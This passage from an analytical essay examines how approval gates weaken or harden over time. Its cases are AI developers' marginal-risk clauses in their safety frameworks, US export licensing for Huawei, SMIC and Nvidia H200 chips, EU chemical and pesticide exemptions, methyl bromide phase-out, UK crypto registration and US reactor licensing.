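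A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. The company's safety advisers routinely consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has a duty to announce a change only when it uses the clause.

Google considers other companies' models when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that if similarly capable public models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low." Google may also accept its own protections against model theft if they match what others apply to similar models.

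Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems." Anthropic's position has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to Williams and colleagues, the only exception related to competitors was for an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

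The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google had no such provisions either. The companies rewrote the stated rule in public, so these changes are not strictly drift. But a rule that refers to competitors can become more lenient without further rewriting.

#### When a rival's model makes safeguards pointless

The case for marginal risk is that withholding something already available protects nobody. Anthropic argued this way about its Fable 5 model, saying the disputed capabilities were already public. Strict safeguards also take time and money. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

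The argument depends partly on how easily people who would cause harm can switch models. Suppose three developers have equally capable models. Two fail to block 1 percent of dangerous requests, and the third fails to block 10 percent. Together they receive 300 dangerous requests, and the two strict developers are considering lowering their safeguards to the third's level.

| | Harmful answers now | Harmful answers if all three are weak |
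|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the weakest model | 30 | 30 |
| Users are spread equally | 12 | 30 |

A determined attacker will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so in the first row the strict developers' safeguards achieve nothing. But someone who gets dangerous health advice from a chatbot probably didn't choose it for being the least safe. Williams and colleagues point out that such accidents are likely to increase with the number of users. They add that two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone, which would make even the first row too optimistic.

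The argument is also stronger when the rival has released its model for anyone to download, because nobody can take the model back. A rival that runs the model on its own computers can still fix or withdraw it, so the model's risk is "unavoidable" only in the sense that other companies can't control it.

#### When every developer cites the others

Suppose five developers offer models that could help someone build a weapon, and the chance of a disaster this year is 10 percent as long as at least one of the models is available. Removing any one model would leave the risk at 10 percent, so each company can correctly report a marginal risk of zero, even though the five models together create the whole 10 percent. A licensing office that accepted this reasoning from each applicant would approve all five.

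Safeguards could also decline step by step, depending on how the clause is worded. If every developer had to stay more protective than the rival it cited, as OpenAI's clause requires, the least protective developer could not use the clause. The others might lower their safeguards nearly to its level, but the lowest level in the industry would not fall. If a developer may instead be slightly riskier than its rivals, on the grounds that the increase is small, the lowest level can fall repeatedly, as in the table of approvals. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a sudden version, in which one company's release leads many others to lower their safeguards at once.

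Even OpenAI's wording works only if OpenAI can measure its rival's safeguards. If a rival blocks 85 percent of dangerous requests, but OpenAI estimates 80 percent and lowers its own rate to 82 percent, OpenAI becomes less protective than the rival without knowing it. The rival could then cite OpenAI to justify lowering its own safeguards. Such errors are likely, since companies keep some safeguards secret and still find it difficult to evaluate their own. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had established whether the model required them.

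Anthropic has adopted some rules that make this reasoning harder to use. It says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. If it relies partly on marginal risk while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected the decision. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval from only two executives. Unlike most gates, these rules require extra work to approve a model rather than to refuse it.

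## What becomes of a presumption of denial in practice

A law can also make approval the harder choice by requiring officials to refuse unless the applicant justifies approval. US export controls are a good test of whether such a presumption of denial leads to refusals, because the House Foreign Affairs Committee has several times published confidential licensing figures from BIS, the export licensing office.

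### Huawei and SMIC

Most American goods can go to China without a license. Exporters need one for items on a government control list, such as advanced chips. But once a Chinese company is on the Entity List, its American suppliers usually need a license for everything, including office furniture. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy decide how strictly to treat each listed company and also review the applications.

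BIS listed the phone and telecom equipment maker Huawei in 2019 and the chipmaker SMIC in December 2020. In October 2021 the House committee released figures for applications involving the two companies between November 9, 2020 and April 20, 2021. *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*, a summary by the law firm Foley Hoag, gives the totals.

| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
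| Applications | 169 | 206 |
| Approved | 113 | 188 |
| Returned without action | 48 | 17 |
| Denied | 2 | 1 |
| No outcome listed | 6 | 0 |
| Approvals as a share of all applications | 66.9% | 91.3% |
| Approvals as a share of listed outcomes | 69.3% | 91.3% |
| Approvals as a share of approvals and denials | 98.3% | 99.5% |

The often-quoted figure of 69 percent for Huawei leaves out the six applications with no listed outcome.

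BIS denied almost nothing outright. The two Huawei denials covered goods worth $57,408,002 and the SMIC denial covered goods worth $57,408,000, so one application probably named both companies. If so, BIS denied only two applications, one of which was for goods worth $2.

Foley Hoag suggests that BIS returned applications because exporters had left out information or had asked for them back, possibly after BIS objected. The returned Huawei applications covered $29.8 billion in goods, compared with $61.4 billion for the approved ones. If most of the exporters whose applications were returned then gave up, BIS stopped about three in ten Huawei applications while recording hardly any refusals.

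BIS called the figures "an arbitrary snapshot in time." The complaint is fair, since the period lasted less than six months and began before SMIC was on the list, but a longer record looks similar. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024) reports that BIS approved 2,641 of 3,934 applications involving listed Chinese companies from 2018 to 2023, or 67 percent. Reuters' *US approved 70 per cent of export licence applications from China* (2023) gives a rate of 69.9 percent for all applications involving China in fiscal year 2022.

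Exporters applying to sell to listed companies therefore won approval almost as often as those applying to sell to China in general. The similar rates don't show that officials were equally strict with both groups, because applications involving listed companies include many more harmless items. A supplier of office chairs, for example, needs a license only if its customer is on the list. Some of the approved Huawei applications were for exercise equipment.

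The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave further explanations when the committee published another set of data, covering early 2022. Its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) says the policies for some well-known companies "are not simply presumptions of denial." For SMIC, the presumption covered only items uniquely needed to make the most advanced chips, and officials reviewed everything else case by case. For Huawei, they reviewed many items for 4G and older networks case by case. BIS added that it publishes its policy for each company, so exporters mostly apply when they expect approval. A listed company may also be only an intermediary in a sale.

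The point about policies is correct, so the presumption covered fewer applications than many critics assumed. The point about exporters is plausible, because they know what they are selling and to whom. Still, about three in ten Huawei applications failed, so exporters often guessed wrong or thought it was worth trying anyway. The totals combine applications under the presumption with those under case-by-case review, so outsiders can't tell how often an exporter overcame the presumption.

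Other evidence suggests that BIS stopped important sales. The 1,293 applications that it denied, returned or revoked from 2018 to 2023 covered $545 billion in goods, compared with $335 billion for those it approved. These are exporters' own estimates, and many exporters ship less than their licenses allow. Huawei's revenue also fell by almost 29 percent in 2021, after it lost access to the most advanced chips and sold its Honor phone brand, largely because of the controls. The controls could still do their target a lot of damage even though BIS approved two-thirds of applications.

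### How much evidence overcomes the presumption

Where a presumption does apply, its effect depends on what the applicant has to show. In US courts, some presumptions require the other side only to produce evidence. Once it does, the presumption no longer applies and the judge weighs the case as usual. A stronger presumption stays in force until the other side persuades the judge.

US export rules don't define "presumption of denial." It could mean that an exporter can overcome the presumption with a signed statement that the customer makes civilian products, which nearly every exporter can supply, or that officials must refuse unless the statement convinces them. The House committee's proposal that it mean denial "in essentially every instance" would settle the question, but it would also make the presumption close to a ban.

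The House committee also objected to who makes the decision. When the departments disagree, the application goes to an Operating Committee that Commerce chairs and also sits on as a member. McClafferty and Mince, two lawyers who summarized the House committee's report, write that decisions without consensus rose by 60 percent over fiscal years 2017 to 2019. The House committee thought Commerce was overriding the others too often and wanted a majority vote. The increase could also mean that the other departments had become stricter. But Commerce promotes American exports as well as controlling them, so it has more reason than the Defense Department to find an exporter's evidence convincing.

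Officials also have trouble checking that evidence after the goods arrive. In many countries, US officers have up to five years after shipment to inspect how a buyer is using an item. In China they have only 180 days and need the Chinese government's approval. Officials are therefore unlikely to discover a false promise about civilian use.

The Commerce Department's inspector general was more positive about the process. *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats from China's Military-Civilian* (Scott, 2024) reports that auditors examined 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that BIS approved over five fiscal years. They found none that broke the rules and judged the process "adequate." By the 3/n rule, up to about 4 percent of the approvals, or roughly 700 licenses, could still have broken the rules.

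The audit is good evidence that licensing officers followed their procedures, but weak evidence that they were strict enough. The procedures include checking the parties' names, the item's classification and its intended use, and getting a senior officer's signature. To check the intended use, auditors confirmed that the exporter's description matched how industry generally uses the item, but a carefully written false description would match too. The rules also do not define how much evidence overcomes a presumption, so an officer could accept very little without breaking them.

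### From presumptive denial to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave up the presumption of denial for one of the most sensitive products it controls, Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) then announced case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips.

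The new policy has many conditions, which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) lists in detail. The main ones require the exporter to show that:

- the sale will not delay orders from US customers or use manufacturing capacity that they need;
- the total computing performance it sends to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States;
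- the chips will not go to military or weapons-related users, and the buyer screens anyone who will use them remotely;
- an independent US laboratory will test every shipment.

The presumption of denial still applies to anyone shipping the chips to China from a third country. Most of the chips are made abroad, so exporters have to bring them into the United States first and pay a 25 percent tariff. ArentFox Schiff suggests that this lets the government collect its share without breaking a law against charging for export licenses.

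Some of these conditions protect American buyers and do little to reduce the risk of military use. The limit of one-half is relative to sales in the United States, so exports to China can grow as fast as those sales. The government also collects a tariff on every approved shipment, so refusing an application now costs it revenue. Licensing officers don't receive the money, but the lost revenue could add to the pressure to approve.

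#### What BIS approved

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing figures for AI chip sales to China. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS approved more than 879,000. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) dates the approvals to December 2025 through May 2026.

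BIS thus approved about 26 percent of the chips requested, but this figure counts chips instead of applications, so it is not an approval rate. BIS might have approved every application but for only a quarter of the chips requested, or approved a quarter of the applications in full. Some of the remaining requests may still have been pending.

The sizes of the approvals suggest that BIS used a standard allowance. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists nine approvals, seven of them for exactly 75,000 chips. Tencent and ByteDance were each approved for 75,000 from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD through a subsidiary. Officials who judged each application purely on its own facts would be unlikely to reach the same number seven times. Such an allowance resembles a general permit with a quota, and it does little to limit a customer that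 can collect one from each supplier.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received approvals, although all four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. That list does not bar exports, so the approvals did not necessarily break the new rule, but they suggest that BIS interpreted "military users" narrowly.

#### What reached China

Far fewer chips arrived than BIS had approved. In February 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). BIS's tables from May 11 list the licenses as "Approved, not shipped." In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, still described exports as "minimal," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

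China also licensed H200 imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip sold for about $30,000, Nvidia sold about 80,000 that quarter, less than a tenth of the number that BIS had approved by May.

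The US license conditions alone do not explain this low figure, because Beijing's restrictions also held back deliveries. The effect of the change in default is also hard to isolate. The President had already decided to allow sales, so officials might have approved just as many chips under the old presumption by treating it as easy to overcome. This was an open change of rule rather than drift, but it shows that a presumption offers little protection when the agency can remove it without a vote in Congress.

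BIS has since tightened some of the rules on the H200. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced chips remotely by renting time in data centers abroad. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters need a license for chips they know will go into a data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to fewer than 800 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters now need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned customers.

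### Applications that nobody decides

While BIS was approving chips for China, many other exporters could not get an answer. Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* cites BIS annual reports showing that the average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025. BIS also processed almost 20 percent fewer applications, so a rise in completed cases does not explain the delay.

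Zheng wrote for the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China. The council also surveyed 31 companies. About two-thirds had waited at least three months for a license, and 31 percent had applications pending for one to two years. Companies with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so these shares may overstate the delays exporters face in general.

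But the official average may be too low, because average processing times usually cover only completed applications. Suppose an office receives 100 applications, decides 80 of them in 40 days each, and leaves the other 20 untouched for a year. Its average processing time is still 40 days. The approval rate also leaves out those 20, since they have been neither approved nor denied.

Reviewers have reasons to leave difficult applications undecided. With h = 10, b = 5 and c = 2, the reviewer in the earlier formula refuses any project with more than a 47 percent chance of being harmful. If this reviewer can also wait, at a loss of 3, mostly from complaints about the delay, then waiting has the smallest expected loss whenever the chance of harm is between 30 and 80 percent. The reviewer therefore approves only below that range and refuses only above it.

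For an exporter, waiting has the same effect as a refusal, but without reasons to answer or a decision to appeal. If the average application takes longer every year, a gate can drift toward stopping everything even though its reviewers almost never refuse. The queue holds back harmless exports along with dangerous ones. The companies in the survey also reported that foreign suppliers offered comparable products for most of their pending sales. If they are right, many of the delays cost American exporters sales without keeping comparable products from China.

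Delays don't affect everyone equally, either. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales. If applicants with political support can get a quick decision from an office that is slow for everyone else, the order in which officials take up applications may matter as much as the standard they apply.

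### Two European bans with exceptions

European law provides two examples of a default stricter than a presumption of denial. In both, legislators banned a group of substances and listed the conditions under which officials may allow them.

#### Hazardous chemicals

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, lists especially hazardous substances, including some that cause cancer. The list had 59 entries by 2022. After a set date, no company may use a listed substance in the EU without authorization. To get it, a company must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Expert committees at the European Chemicals Agency review the evidence, and the European Commission decides.

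In roughly the first decade, companies submitted more than 200 applications, and the Commission refused only a handful. The courts have since found that it was too lenient in some prominent cases. In 2016 it authorized DCC Maastricht to sell two lead-based pigments, mainly for paints and plastics, even though other manufacturers said they had substitutes. The Commission limited the authorization to uses that needed the pigments' performance, and required companies to report later on whether alternatives were available.

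Sweden sued, and in *Sweden v Commission* (2019) the EU's General Court annulled the authorization. It held that the applicant must prove there is no alternative, that the Commission must refuse if significant doubt remains, and that the Commission can't use conditions to make up for gaps in an application. In 2021 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected the Commission's appeal. Two years later, in *Parliament v Commission*, it annulled a much broader authorization for chromium trioxide, a chemical used in metal plating, but left the authorization in force for up to a year to avoid disrupting industry.

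These rulings clarified who has to prove what and what happens if doubt remains, both of which US export rules leave vague. But the pigment company had already held its authorization for more than two years before the first judgment. REACH also lets a company that applies on time keep using a substance until the Commission decides, so a slow review favors the applicant.

Supporters of REACH argue that approval rates miss its main effect, because they leave out the many companies that switch to other substances and never apply. The regulation is designed to encourage this. Preparing an application often costs more than €100,000, and an authorization must be reviewed after a set number of years, so finding a substitute may be cheaper. For some listed substances, including the fragrance ingredient musk xylene, nobody applied.

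The argument is plausible, but a lack of applications does not prove it. Perfume makers had largely abandoned musk xylene before the ban took effect. Companies can also move production abroad, because importers generally do not need authorization for finished products that contain a listed substance. A better test would compare the use of listed substances with the use of similar unlisted ones, and check whether the replacements are safer.

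#### Banned pesticides

EU pesticide law lets a national government grant an emergency authorization for an unapproved product, for up to 120 days, if a danger to crops "cannot be contained by any other reasonable means." In 2018 the EU banned the outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, which are insecticides that harm bees. Pesticide Action Network Europe, a campaign group, counted 236 emergency authorizations for 14 banned pesticides from 2019 through 2022, and almost half were for neonicotinoids.

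That count excludes rejected requests, so it gives no approval rate. Some of the authorizations may have been justified. The European Food Safety Authority examined 17 of them for sugar beet in 2021 and concluded that all met the test, because farmers had no adequate alternative or because pests might become resistant to the remaining products. But when a pest problem returns every spring, it is a normal part of growing sugar beet, and granting a new emergency authorization each year gives farmers less reason to change their methods and manufacturers less reason to develop a substitute.

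In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a Belgian case that governments could not use the emergency exception to allow seeds treated with pesticides that the EU had expressly banned for that use. France then dropped its plan to exempt sugar beet for another year.

Britain kept the emergency exception after leaving the EU, and approved a neonicotinoid for sugar beet every year from 2021 through 2024. Farmers could use it only if disease was forecast to affect more than a set share of the crop. The government raised that threshold from 9 percent in 2021 to 65 percent by 2024, so the condition became stricter even as the exception became routine. In 2025 the government refused the application, which suggests that repeated exceptions do not always become permanent.

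### How a presumption loses its force

These cases show four ways a presumption of denial, or even a ban, can end up allowing what it was meant to stop.

- Carve-outs remove some activities from the gate altogether. When BIS restricted advanced chip technology for China in October 2022, it did not require companies to get a license before sharing that technology with Chinese nationals working in the United States. BIS wanted American companies to keep access to foreign talent. Scott found that it relied on those companies to prevent leaks but had no program to check their controls. No approval rate covers this technology, because nobody has to apply.
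- Special policies keep the license requirement but apply a milder test to certain customers or products, such as Huawei's older network equipment. The milder test may end up covering most applications, while legislators continue to think of the company as subject to a presumption of denial.
- An undefined rebuttal test allows officials to accept weaker evidence over time without any change to the written rule. This is drift in the strict sense, and it is the hardest route to detect from outside, because someone would have to compare the evidence in old and new applications.
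- Repeated exceptions turn a temporary permission into a regular one. Each renewal is easier to justify than the first approval, since the applicant can point to last year's decision and to the farmers or factories that now depend on it.

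## Gates that went on refusing, and what that cost

Temporary exceptions don't always become routine. In 2005 developed countries banned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, and allowed exemptions one year at a time. The exemptions shrank until, by 2024, only one country still had one. Approval also stayed hard to get for years for cryptocurrency firms in Britain and nuclear reactors in the United States, though these gates kept out some good projects as well as bad ones.

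### Methyl bromide

Farmers injected methyl bromide into soil to kill worms, fungi and weeds before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to phase out production and imports of the chemical by 2005, except for "critical uses." Developing countries had until 2015.

Farmers can't apply to the treaty's members directly. In the United States, they applied to the Environmental Protection Agency, which used their applications to assess whether alternatives were technically and economically feasible for each use. The government then nominated the uses it supported, usually about two years ahead.

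An international committee of specialists evaluates the nominations, as in TEAP's *MBTOC Interim CUN Recommendations* (2024). It applies criteria that the treaty's members adopted in 1997:

- Losing methyl bromide for this use would significantly disrupt a market.
- No feasible alternative is acceptable for health and the environment.
- Users have done what they feasibly can to reduce the amount they use and the amount that escapes.
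- Existing stocks cannot meet the need.
- Someone is working to develop alternatives and get them approved.

The committee recommends a tonnage, which may be lower than the government requested. All the treaty's members then decide at their annual meeting, normally by consensus, and each government divides its allowance among users. Permission for one year gives no right to permission for the next. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2014) relied on decisions from two annual meetings to authorize uses in 2014 and 2015, and EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015) relied on a decision from a third meeting to authorize uses in 2016.

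The United States was the largest user. Its exemptions fell as follows.

| Year | US critical uses allowed (tonnes) | Share of 1991 consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 26% |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 17% |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 8% |
| 2013 | 562 | 2% |
| 2015 | 377 | 1.5% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |
| 2017 | 0 | 0% |

The gate looked lax at first. The treaty limited US production and imports to 30 percent of the 1991 level in 2003 and 2004, yet American users could use 37 percent of that level in the first year of the ban, partly from stockpiles. That total includes 610,665 kilograms that the EPA (2005) added about three weeks before the year ended.

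The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA, arguing that companies already held enough methyl bromide that they did not need to make more. They held nearly 10,000 tonnes at the start of 2005, more than the whole year's exemption. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2006, ruling that the treaty members' decisions on exemptions were not law that US courts could enforce.

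The total later fell mainly because the nominations shrank. The treaty's members usually allowed most of the tonnage that the United States nominated, so the approval rate would have shown little of the decline. Growers had to make their case again every year while alternatives improved, and a government that expected hard questions from the committee had reason to drop its weakest requests first. In 2024 the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol noted "significant reductions" in nominations by many countries. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported only one exemption for 2024, and its figures for 2025 also show one.

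Growers paid for new equipment and sometimes lost part of their crop while they learned other methods. Some substitutes were also dangerous. California approved methyl iodide for strawberry fields in 2010 over the objections of scientific advisers who considered it too toxic, and its manufacturer withdrew it from the US market in 2012.

The treaty also left a large group of uses outside the gate. Exporters and border officials may still fumigate logs, grain and fruit with methyl bromide to stop pests from spreading between countries. These quarantine and pre-shipment uses have consumed roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide, more than the entire US exemption for 2005. Companies report them separately, as EPA's *What Methyl Bromide Reporting Forms Should I Complete?* shows, but no government has to nominate them and no committee has to find them necessary. They have not declined as critical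 uses did. Even so, atmospheric methyl bromide fell by more than a quarter between the late 1990s and 2020, so the ban did more than shift consumption between categories.

### Cryptocurrency firms in Britain

Since January 2020, firms that exchange or store cryptoassets such as bitcoin for customers in the United Kingdom have had to register with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's main financial regulator. They must show they can comply with the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, and that the people in charge are fit to run the business.

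The FCA's *Feedback on good and poor quality applications* explains why applications fail. The FCA will not approve a firm that misunderstands the risks of its own products or relies on a parent company's policies without showing how they apply. It also objects when a compliance officer with no experience in a subject trains staff in it. Firms should not expect FCA staff to suggest solutions, which leaves less room for the bargaining that goes on at other gates.

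The FCA "rejects" an application that lacks required information and "refuses" one that does not meet the conditions for registration. The table combines data from the feedback page and the FCA's *Information on registration applications under 5MLD for the use of cryptoassets* (2022). The row for May 2022 to January 2024 is the total minus the other periods.

| Period | Outcomes | Registered | Rejected | Refused | Withdrawn |
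|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30 | 4 (13%) | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| 2021 | 122 | 25 (20%) | 20 | 1 | 76 |
| January to early May 2022 | 47 | 6 (13%) | 1 | 3 | 37 |
| May 2022 to January 2024 | 121 | 11 (9%) | 14 | 7 | 89 |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | 31 | 4 (13%) | 9 | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 351 | 50 (14%) | 44 | 13 | 244 |

The FCA formally refused only 13 applications in five years, because most unsuccessful applicants withdrew first. The approval rate is 14 percent if we include withdrawals, but 79 percent if we count only registrations and refusals, as some licensing statistics do.

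But not every withdrawal means the gate stopped a bad firm. The FCA says firms commonly withdrew because they expected a refusal, planned to reapply with more information, or turned out not to need registration. The FCA had also given 106 firms temporary registration, which let them keep trading while they waited.

The FCA blamed the applicants, telling VIXIO, a regulatory news service, that most applications "continue to be poor" despite its guidance. But detailed guidance arrived late. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *Crypto-ing the line* that the FCA published its feedback only after it had received more than 300 applications. Until then, firms had to guess what a good application looked like, and some probably failed because they guessed wrong.

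The industry complained mainly that the FCA was driving away business the government wanted. In April 2022 Rishi Sunak, then the finance minister, had promised to make Britain a global hub for cryptoassets. City AM's *FCA goes six months without registering a single crypto firm* reported that 86 percent of the 29 applications the agency had considered in a year failed. Approval was also slow, taking an average of 497 days in one year and 311 in the next, according to Finance Magnates' *UK crypto registration applications fall 51% over three years*. A start-up that has done nothing wrong may run out of money in that time.

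Nobody knows how much crime this prevented. The FCA's figures don't show what happened to the unsuccessful firms, some of which may have served the same customers from abroad. Nobody has run a planted test like GAO's to see whether reviewers can tell an honest firm from a criminal one with good paperwork.

#### Why approvals rose after April 2025

Comsure's *FCA speeds up crypto approvals in response to critics* reports that the FCA approved five of the first 11 applications it settled after April 2025, including those from BlackRock and Standard Chartered. City AM's *Cryptoasset approvals surge as FCA softens stance* later counted 13 approvals in the year to April 2026, more than twice as many as in 2024. Rejections fell from nine to one, and applications from 27 to 22.

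Brett Hillis, the lawyer who obtained these figures, suggested "self-selection" as an explanation, since firms now knew what the FCA would accept. This could explain a higher approval rate but not a higher number of approvals. If weak firms had stayed away and nothing else had changed, the FCA would have kept registering about four firms a year. For the number to rise to 13, more good firms must have applied, weak firms must have improved, or the FCA must have cleared old cases or lowered its standard.

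Large financial companies have started applying, which suggests that the applicants are stronger, but years of political pressure also make a lower standard plausible. Thirteen approvals are too few to tell how much each contributed. That would require comparing successful applications from 2026 with unsuccessful ones from earlier years.

Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA webpage on cryptoasset firms registration under the MLRs* (2026) explains that registered firms need a new authorization under broader financial rules, which the FCA expects to take effect on October 25, 2027. If the FCA judges these firms afresh, it will have a chance to correct earlier mistakes.

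### Nuclear reactors in the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has seldom denied a reactor license, yet for decades very few companies built reactors. According to President Trump's May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were completed, but only two authorized since then have entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC for guarding against "the most remote risks" while ignoring the harm this caution does to the country.

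Reviews are expensive. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and applicants also pay for their own analysis. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labor on the information needed for one design application, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. The NRC then reviewed the application in 42 months, as planned.

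Costs like these are a poor way to select good projects because they deter safe projects as well as harmful ones, whereas a strict reviewer deters mainly harmful ones. If an application costs $500 million, a company won't apply for a project worth less than that, even if it is certain of approval.

Expensive reviews were only one obstacle to new reactors. Newsio's *Trump's nuclear power push weakens regulator and poses safety risks* (2025) recounts that two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia ran $18 billion over budget and seven years late, and that a utility in South Carolina abandoned two more during construction. The NRC had approved all four. Cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand also made new reactors less attractive.

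Whatever the cause, the lack of reactors may have led to deaths. By a widely cited European estimate, coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and gas about 3, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes well under one. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so by these figures it would prevent roughly 200 deaths a year if it replaced coal, or 20 if it replaced gas. Modern American coal and gas plants are probably cleaner than those in the estimate, so the true numbers may be lower. As with the FDA's caution, few of the victims would connect their illness to a regulator's decision.

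#### Oklo's denial

The best-known denial came in January 2022, when the NRC turned down Oklo, a California company that wanted to build a very small reactor in Idaho. The NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) sets out the history.

Oklo applied in March 2020. NRC staff found large gaps in the application, but instead of returning it, they invented a two-step process that gave Oklo five months to fill the gaps before the full review. The main questions were how Oklo had identified the worst plausible accident, and why it thought no equipment for controlling the reactor, removing heat or containing radioactive material needed the strictest safety classification. Staff held public meetings, examined Oklo's internal documents and sent written questions. They judged that the answers described concepts without enough technical detail. In December 2020 Oklo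 asked staff to pause the review. It submitted two new reports in July 2021 and revised them in October, but staff found no substantial new information.

The NRC denied Oklo's application for lack of information, without concluding that the reactor was unsafe, and left the company free to try again. The export licensing office would probably have counted the same outcome as "returned without action."

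An earlier case shows the opposite labeling problem, a denial listed as a withdrawal. A licensing board ruled that the company proposing the Calvert Cliffs 3 reactor in Maryland could not hold a license because it was owned by a French state-controlled utility. According to Utility Dive, this was the first time the NRC had upheld a license denial for a commercial reactor. Yet the NRC's *Combined License Applications for New Reactors* lists Calvert Cliffs 3 as "withdrawn," along with several projects that nobody denied.

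#### Fixed deadlines and faster approvals

Congress began to change the NRC's incentives with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which directed the agency to regulate efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. The President's 2025 order went further, calling for a final decision within 18 months on any new reactor and within one year on an application to keep an existing one running. To enforce these deadlines, the order capped the fees the NRC can collect, so a review that runs long costs the agency money.

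The deadlines only require the NRC to decide, so it can still refuse. But if the evidence is inconclusive after 18 months, reviewers can't keep asking questions, and they may find it easier to approve with conditions than to turn down a company that has cooperated throughout.

In a May 2026 press release, the NRC (2026) listed its approvals over the previous year, including a construction permit for TerraPower's advanced reactor in Wyoming, the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan, and license renewals for 18 reactors. In September it gave the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned utility, a permit to build a small reactor at Clinch River. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports that the review took 14 months, four fewer than planned. In November the NRC issued a permit for four reactors at a Dow chemical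 site in Texas, on an 18-month schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

Fast reviews aren't necessarily careless. The TVA already had a permit certifying that the site was suitable, and its reactor design builds on an earlier one. In Texas, the NRC was reviewing a type of reactor it had not permitted for almost 60 years, so that review is a harder test. The Texas plant will also need a separate license to operate, which gives the NRC a second chance to find problems.

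A rule from October 2026 also affects who checks an application, by letting companies use test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and War. Thirteen organizations had criticized the proposed version as a "rubber stamp" in Beyond Nuclear and NIRS's *13 Organizations* (2026). Under the final version, companies must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). This is a safer use of precedent than accepting a new reactor because it resembles an old one, as long as reviewers look for differences the company has missed.

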